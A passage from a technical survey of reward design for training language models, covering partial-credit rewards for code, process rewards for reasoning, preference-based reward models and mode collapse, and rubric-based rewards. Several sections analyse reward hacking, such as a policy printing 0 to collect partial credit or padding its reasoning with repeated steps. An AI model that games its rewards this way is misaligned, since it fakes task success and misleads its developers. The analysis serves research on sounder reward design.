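However, the weights depend on what the agent submits. Suppose it also submits `return True`, which lets everyone vote. The tests for ages 5, 10, 17, 19 and 20 now have a weight of 1/4 each, and the test for age 18 has a weight of 1/2. `return True` scores 3/4 and patch A scores 1/2, although `return True` fails three tests and patch A fails only one.

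CodeLift did better than the alternatives in experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved 26.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.6% after training with an all-or-nothing reward and 38.3% with CodeLift. Balancing new and existing tests with a harmonic mean prevented the collapse but reached only 34.5%. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, which has more complex tasks, CodeLift reached 20.2%, compared with 16.5% for the all-or-nothing reward and 19.5% for another method that adjusts test weights during training. Xu and colleagues used the same random seed for every training run, so the 0.7-point difference between CodeLift and that method could be due to chance.

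### Credit for code that parses and runs

A weak model may pass no tests at all, which makes even the share of tests passed useless. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give credit for earlier stages:

| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

They chose these stages after finding that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because the code computed the answer but didn't print it. Their evidence is only a pilot with 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid code for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test for only one prompt. Two other reinforcement learning versions wrote valid code less often than the starting model.

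The scheme's reward values can also train a policy to write useless programs. Suppose a policy can either make a real attempt, which passes every test 40% of the time and otherwise crashes, or write a program that always prints 0. Real attempts earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 on average. Printing 0 earns at least 0.6, so training would favour it.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rewards separately by training DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model that refines a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. The scores are the percentage of problems that the model solved in all three attempts.

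| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Similarity to a reference | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Static checks | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

Rewarding valid syntax alone gave half the score that test rewards did on the hardest benchmark, probably because the model learned to write tidy programs that don't work. Static checks did best. They used Pylint, which looks for problems such as undefined names and unreachable code without running the code. Rewarding similarity was more useful on easier problems, perhaps because their solutions vary less. A second diffusion model benefited less from static checks, and it is unclear whether any of these results apply to ordinary language models.

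### Rewarding steps of reasoning

An outcome reward for a mathematics problem checks only the final answer. It can reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, and it gives 0 both to nonsense and to a solution with one slip in the last line. A process reward scores each step instead. Early work looked promising. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that training on outcomes alone often produced unreliable reasoning and that supervising the steps reduced the errors. Lightman and colleagues soon reported strong results from process rewards in mathematics.

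*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, automated judging and sampled continuations as sources of step labels. The best-known human dataset is PRM800K, in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. Math-Shepherd uses sampled continuations instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This measures how useful the step is to that model, not whether it is valid. A correct but unusual step can score badly if the model can't continue from it, and a wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects it. A later method, PRIME, infers step rewards from the final outcomes during training and needs no separate step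 labels.

The method that needs the fewest resources compares each step with a worked solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
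|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 0.56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 0.22 |

The process reward improved the answers by ten percentage points over the outcome reward but made the reasoning worse. Only about 10 of its 45 chains of reasoning were valid, compared with 18 for the outcome reward. Its chains were also much longer than the reference solutions, and some repeated steps. The formula helps explain this, because a solution with two right steps and one wrong one scores 2/3, and repeating a right step raises the score to 3/4 if the program counts the repeat. Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference, but this leaves room for some padding. Adding a small outcome reward seems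 to have mostly fixed the reasoning, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 45 problems and one tiny model.

Comparing solutions with a single reference also penalizes other valid derivations. Suppose a shop sells three boxes, each with four red pens and five blue ones. To find the total number of pens, the reference solution multiplies 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, then adds them to get 27. A pupil instead adds 4 + 5 = 9 and multiplies by 3. This solution is correct and shorter, but it scores 0.5 because only one of its two steps matches the reference. Harder problems can be solved in more ways. To solve 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, one person might factor it into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) while another uses the quadratic formula and gets √(289y²) along the way, so their solutions may have nothing in common before the last line.

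*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses that equation and has a 32-billion-parameter judge look for five milestones instead of matching the text. This allows more than one route, but a judge can make other kinds of errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model rewards steps that only look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

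Tests can score a coding agent's progress without a reference derivation, because they can be run on the code at any point, however the agent got there. CodeLift saves a copy of the project whenever the agent runs its own tests, scores each copy with the hidden tests, and credits the actions that led to it. An agent that fixes the bug and later breaks it again still gets credit for the fix. CodeLift raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 35.8% to 38.3%, but made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro (19.9% against 20.2%). *SWE-Ladder* (October 2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for coding agents still gives one reward to the whole attempt.

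### Making success worth more than partial credit

The simplest protection is to keep partial credit small. If the stages in Sijwali and Saha's scheme were worth a tenth as much, real attempts would earn about 0.41 on average and printing 0 would earn 0.06. Under GRPO, however, this protection works only in groups where some attempt succeeds. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group of failures that score 0.02 and 0.06 produces the same advantages as one whose scores are 0.2 and 0.6.

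Developers can also give later steps more credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* weights its five milestones at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, because equal credit can leave a policy stuck repeating the easy early steps.

A stricter design rewards good intermediate work only when the final result is right. Posterior GRPO, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, rewards the quality of reasoning about code only if the final program is correct. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two rewards, one for making small edits and one for code that builds and passes its tests, so an agent can't score well by leaving the code alone or by rewriting everything. This halved the size of one model's edits, and on code by the four other models it also raised the share of edits that built and passed their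 tests. However, these conditions help to choose between successes but provide little or no guidance when every attempt fails, which is where partial credit was supposed to help.

Potential-based shaping gives credit during an attempt without changing which policy is best. Let Φₜ be the partial credit for the work after step t, such as the share of valid steps. The bonus for each step is the change in credit, Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁. Over T steps the bonuses add up to

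(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

If the developer sets Φ_T to 0 at the end of every attempt, the total bonus is −Φ₀ whatever the policy does, so the total rewards of attempts at the same prompt differ only by final success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as a sound basis for process rewards. But the guarantee covers only bonuses of this form, and adding up step scores, as many process rewards do, can change the best policy. The method also needs a training algorithm that credits individual steps. If the algorithm uses only a single reward per attempt, the bonuses add the same constant to every attempt at a prompt and have no effect.

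Another approach keeps the total reward fixed and divides it among the parts of a patch. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to score the whole patch and another to distribute that score over the edited lines. When a patch fails, the second model's training labels come mostly from the error report, which shows the edited lines the program was running when it failed. These labels are noisy, and most of the improvement came from the score for the whole patch.

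## Reward models and disagreement about what is better

When no program can check an answer, developers can ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

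A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer A, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change it. Two terrible essays can produce the same comparison as two excellent ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether either essay is good. Regression on ratings avoids this problem because it trains the model to predict each response's quality on a fixed scale.

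People use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both ratings and comparisons for aesthetic judgments. With ratings from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons produced more agreement. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings.

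### When 60% prefer one answer

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. If g is the gap between the scores, the expected loss is

−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

This is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A but chose B by mistake 40% of the time. A single score therefore can't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. It also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority would rate A 4 and B 3, while the minority would rate A 1 and B 5. The average ratings are 2.8 for A and 3.8 for B, so regression on ratings scores B higher. Bradley-Terry scores A higher because each person's comparison counts equally.

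### From a 60% majority to 98% of responses

Reinforcement learning can turn this small gap into a near-certainty. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀, is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so for one prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

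J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare the probabilities of any two responses:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

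With a gap of ln 1.5, the last factor is 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows how A's share of these two responses depends on β and on the starting model.

| Penalty weight β | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
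| 0.5 | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, because expected reward is a weighted average of the responses' scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51% majority is enough for a policy to always give the preferred response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already observed that maximising reward alone collapses a model's distribution of outputs.

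Whether this collapse is a problem depends on how people use the model. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, each person asks once, and the model knows nothing about them, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Collapse does more harm when a user wants several ideas, or when the model could ask what the user prefers but has learned to produce only A.

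A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily make the policy match people's preferences, because it also preserves the starting model's biases. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. Xiao and colleagues found that for pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response. They suggest that length may be the cause, since a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

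Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the objective becomes the expected value of r(y) − log π(y). The best policy is then proportional to e^(r(y)), which gives A 60% and B 40% whatever the starting model. But over all possible text, this policy would also give some probability to each of a vast number of nonsensical responses. They therefore use the bonus only for responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

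With β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. But responses became more than twice as long on average, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.82 to 5.64. A policy that matches the reward model would also reproduce any mistakes in the reward model's estimate of the split.

### How irrelevant answers change the winner

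Comparisons among more than two responses cause another problem. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, about 0.31 above A's. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without C, A would have scored higher than B.

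Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. When raters differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's input, which the paper calls hidden context, the model's scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

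Borda count isn't obviously a bad rule, since B is a reasonable compromise in the example that nobody ranks last. But the theorem assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, and developers choose which pairs to show. If they rarely show C, A wins. Annotators also have a reason to lie under this rule. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

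Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with a clearly bad outcome. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. Most students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention them less. As a result, low-income students may miss information they badly need, while the majority are only spared a little reading.

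Regression on how much each student benefits would give mentioning the grants the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons give the right order if the differences between raters follow the same distribution for every response, but that condition fails in cases like this one, where some responses are more divisive than others.

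### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If A wins a comparison with B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. A 60% win rate requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25. The difference in means could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. A single pair can't show which is right, so the model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other responses.

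They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed. When it represented each score as a bell curve, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model had detected the hidden disagreement.

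The predicted spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. For a distributional model that spread its probability over a fixed set of scores, the figure was 32.1% when responses were ranked by their average score, but only 13.4% when they were ranked by the bottom 1% of their score distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking responses by their worst plausible score penalises any response that people disagree about. That makes sense for dangerous advice, but it would be a poor way to judge poetry because a poem that many people love would rank low if some people hated it.

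Later tests suggest that these models can detect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted annotators' disagreements by cause. They also found that ordinary reward models treated divisive pairs of responses much like pairs on which annotators agreed, while models that predicted a mean and variance could identify the divisive responses. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on the full set of five-point ratings identified them better still.

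A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent a population split between people who love a response and people who hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a model that starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can have several peaks.

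Wang and colleagues compared these samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, using three distance measures for which lower values are better. Their baseline predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response.

| Measure | Helpfulness, diffusion model | Helpfulness, baseline | Correctness, diffusion model | Correctness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
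| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Total absolute difference | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was better on all three measures for helpfulness but on only one for correctness. Its helpfulness scores had several peaks for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were all within a point of each other. Several peaks are therefore only a weak sign of disagreement.

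The spread of the scores was most useful for deciding when to trust the reward model. On RMB, a benchmark for reward models, ignoring the least certain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. When the model had to choose the best of 32 responses every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. A policy trained with the diffusion model as its reward model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for a policy trained with the best ordinary reward model tested.

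A distribution of scores doesn't by itself prevent collapse. If developers reduce it to one number for reinforcement learning, such as the mean or a low percentile, the policy still concentrates on the responses where that number is highest.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Several studies have tested how reward models and language models handle questions with many good answers. Jiang and colleagues gathered 18,750 human ratings and 12,500 human comparisons of responses to 50 queries from their open-ended collection, mentioned earlier. Twenty-five people judged each item. They then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges.

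The models' scores correlated less well with human ratings among responses that people rated about equally and where annotators disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to responses that people consider equally good, so training favours one for no good reason.

Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect. If a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error, and both the ratings and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. Among responses whose average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 0.45, although the reward model is just as accurate. Averages are also noisier where annotators disagree. The results therefore don't show that reward models make larger errors on these responses. But even errors of the usual size matter, because reinforcement learning amplifies them. If a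 reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good responses 0.41 higher, a policy that was equally likely to choose either before training with β = 0.1 will choose the higher-scored response 98% of the time.

The paper is better known for its claim that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving similar responses to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 25 models and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

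*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that the baseline was too low. The original paper compared these similarities with those between responses to different prompts (median about 0.11). Any two responses about time will be more alike than a response about time and one about oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

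This stricter baseline explains much of the similarity but not all of it. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same prompt still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the time metaphors form two groups, but their own counts show even more concentration on one idea. In the original data they reanalysed, 90.2% of responses used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer metaphors.

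Neither study shows whether people would give more varied responses than models. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so models might use it often because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether better prompts could increase variety. One prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This made the responses' embeddings spread in more directions, and the measure of that spread rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within each model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all 15 models. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so it is less clear that prompting produces more ideas. They did not measure quality.

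All of this concerns how similar the responses are. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine the human ratings, so their criticisms do not affect the results about reward models and judges.

### Rewarding variety as well as quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train models with a method called DARLING. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

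Suppose a policy writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality score of 0.9, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes keep the full 0.9. A unique joke with a quality score of 0.1 would get only 0.1, because the method multiplies quality by variety instead of adding them.

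The table compares DARLING with GRPO, which rewarded quality alone. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's. The creative writing scores are Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess. The last column counts how many responses to the same prompt have different meanings.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval wins | Creative writing | Distinct responses |
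|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Rewarding quality alone more than halved the variety of the smaller model's answers. DARLING restored that variety and also improved quality, perhaps because a policy that tries more approaches finds better ones. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

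The count of distinct responses is biased towards DARLING, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the classifier used for this test. The quality scores come from AI judges, so they aren't direct evidence that people would prefer the responses.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the best policy gives every good response the same probability. A developer first chooses a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, let z be the one that the starting model was most likely to write. Every good response y then gets the reward

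r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy cancels π₀(y), so every good response gets the same probability. Responses that are less likely under the starting model get a larger bonus, which exactly offsets its bias against them. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved the quality and variety of outputs from language models and from models that design molecules.

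Both methods encourage variety, but they aim for different splits between answers. If A and B both pass the threshold, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues aims for an even split, whether 60% or 95% of people prefer A. The entropy bonus of Xiao and colleagues aims to match those preferences, with a split of 60:40 or 95:5. An even split is better for brainstorming, where the user wants to see every good option, while a proportional split is better for showing how opinion divides. Neither is ideal when the user wants only one answer and the model could ask what they prefer.

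## Rubrics as rewards for open-ended answers and plans

An ordinary reward model scores a response without giving reasons. With a rubric, a person or a model first writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, such as "stays within the budget", and a judge then checks each response against them.

### From prompt to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that many later researchers have adapted. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

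r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

If the only criterion is "the final answer is 27", the formula becomes r = wc/w = c. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other answer, which is the ordinary reward for problems that a program can check.

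The rewards then drive GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, which favours responses that score above the average of their group.

Very different responses can have the same total. Suppose a family asks for a three-day plan for visiting Rome on a fixed budget.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the budget | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Visits each museum on a day when it is open | 1.0 | yes | yes |
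| Groups nearby sights together | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Suggests restaurants | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both plans get a reward of 0.67, so training favours them equally. But the family can't afford plan A, while plan B only means more walking and finding their own restaurants. A slightly higher weight on the budget would give plan B the higher reward. But the budget would need more weight than all the other criteria combined to guarantee that an over-budget plan never outscores an affordable one.

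Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the budget as decisive, but nobody can see exactly how it weighed the criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026) extends this approach to two judges. It calculates each judge's expected rating from its token probabilities and gives more weight to the judge whose probabilities are less spread out.

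### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training with implicit aggregation produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's direct ratings without a rubric.

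Implicit aggregation did better overall than the weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt. The HealthBench result partly reflects the choice of judge, because GPT-4o mini scored the responses in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so the smaller gain there is firmer evidence that the model improved.

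In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric-based methods here used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
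| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. A rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either. Comparisons between rubrics and direct ratings therefore overstate the benefit of the rubric format when the rubric's writer saw a reference answer and the judge giving direct ratings did not.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of passes

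Exam designers have long faced the problem of equal totals. They use item response theory, which estimates a candidate's ability from which questions the candidate got right, not just how many. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics. They assume that a response has a single underlying quality z, and that its chance of meeting a criterion is

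P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ(t) is again the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. The criterion's difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, with a prior that pulls it towards the average.

Suppose three criteria carry equal points, have a discrimination of 1 and differ only in difficulty. The prior is a standard bell curve.

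| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy criterion (b = −1) | pass | fail |
| Medium criterion (b = 0) | pass | pass |
| Hard criterion (b = 1) | fail | pass |
| Share of points | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Estimated quality | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Response 2 gets a lower reward because good responses rarely fail an easy criterion but often fail a hard one. But if two weak responses each pass only one of these criteria, the one that passes the hard criterion gets the higher reward.

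A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and training updates these predictions. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria satisfied on four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so the evidence that the method improves quality is weak.

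The evidence that the judge can check fewer criteria is stronger. The same model can choose which criteria the judge should check next by estimating which verdicts would be most informative about the current responses. When the judge checked only half the criteria, chosen this way, the average score was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with every criterion checked.

The method assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. A travel rubric that rewards both low cost and comfort violates this assumption, since a plan may fail one criterion because it does well on the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that estimating several qualities could handle such trade-offs.

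### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

Deciding whether a story is original is hard without something to compare it with. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge compare two responses instead. The judge first lists the important differences between them and then writes weighted criteria for those differences. General guidelines, which the researchers call a meta-rubric, tell it what to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable. For each criterion it gives a score vₖ from −2, if the first response is much worse, to 2, if it is much better. The overall preference is

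s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Both Rome plans visit museums on the right days, so a rubric for comparing them can omit that criterion. If the judge rates plan A much worse on the budget (−2) and slightly better on grouping sights and suggesting restaurants (+1 each), A's score with the original weights is (−2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3)/2.0 = −0.5. The comparison favours plan B because the ratings reflect how serious the overspending is, which a yes-or-no mark can't do.

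Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead choose one response at random and compare each of the others with it, which takes seven. But each comparison uses different criteria, so the rewards aren't on exactly the same scale. Separate programs check objective requirements, such as word counts.

The system outperformed open reward models and specially trained judges on four reward-model benchmarks, although its own judge had no special training. Jia and colleagues also trained better policies with the system than with an ordinary reward model.

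Comparisons lose some information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a judge marks two responses against the same rubric, a developer can work out which one the rubric favours. But a preference alone doesn't show which criteria either response met.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this detail by comparing every pair of responses under every criterion. It records the win rates in a table with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. A criterion gets more weight if its win rates differ widely across responses and if its column doesn't largely repeat another. The method combines these weights with the rubric's original ones.

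It then constructs two imaginary responses, one with the best win rate in each column and the other with the worst. If D⁺ is a response's distance from the best and D⁻ its distance from the worst, its reward is

r = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Shen and colleagues argue that a weighted average lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, while distances distinguish such responses. But their formula doesn't always favour balanced responses. Suppose two criteria count equally and the group's scores on each run from 0 to 1.

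| Scores on the two criteria | Average | Distance-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 and 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

When the average is above 0.5, the formula gives a higher score to the balanced response than to the uneven one. Below 0.5 it gives the uneven response the higher score, and at exactly 0.5 it scores them equally.

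Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged its scores on four writing and conversation benchmarks. MatrixReward scored 63.0. Replacing the distances with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered the score to 59.8. Replacing the comparisons instead with separate scores for each response lowered it from 63.0 to 57.9, so the comparisons contributed more than the distance formula. The best method that scored each response separately with a standard reward reached 56.1.

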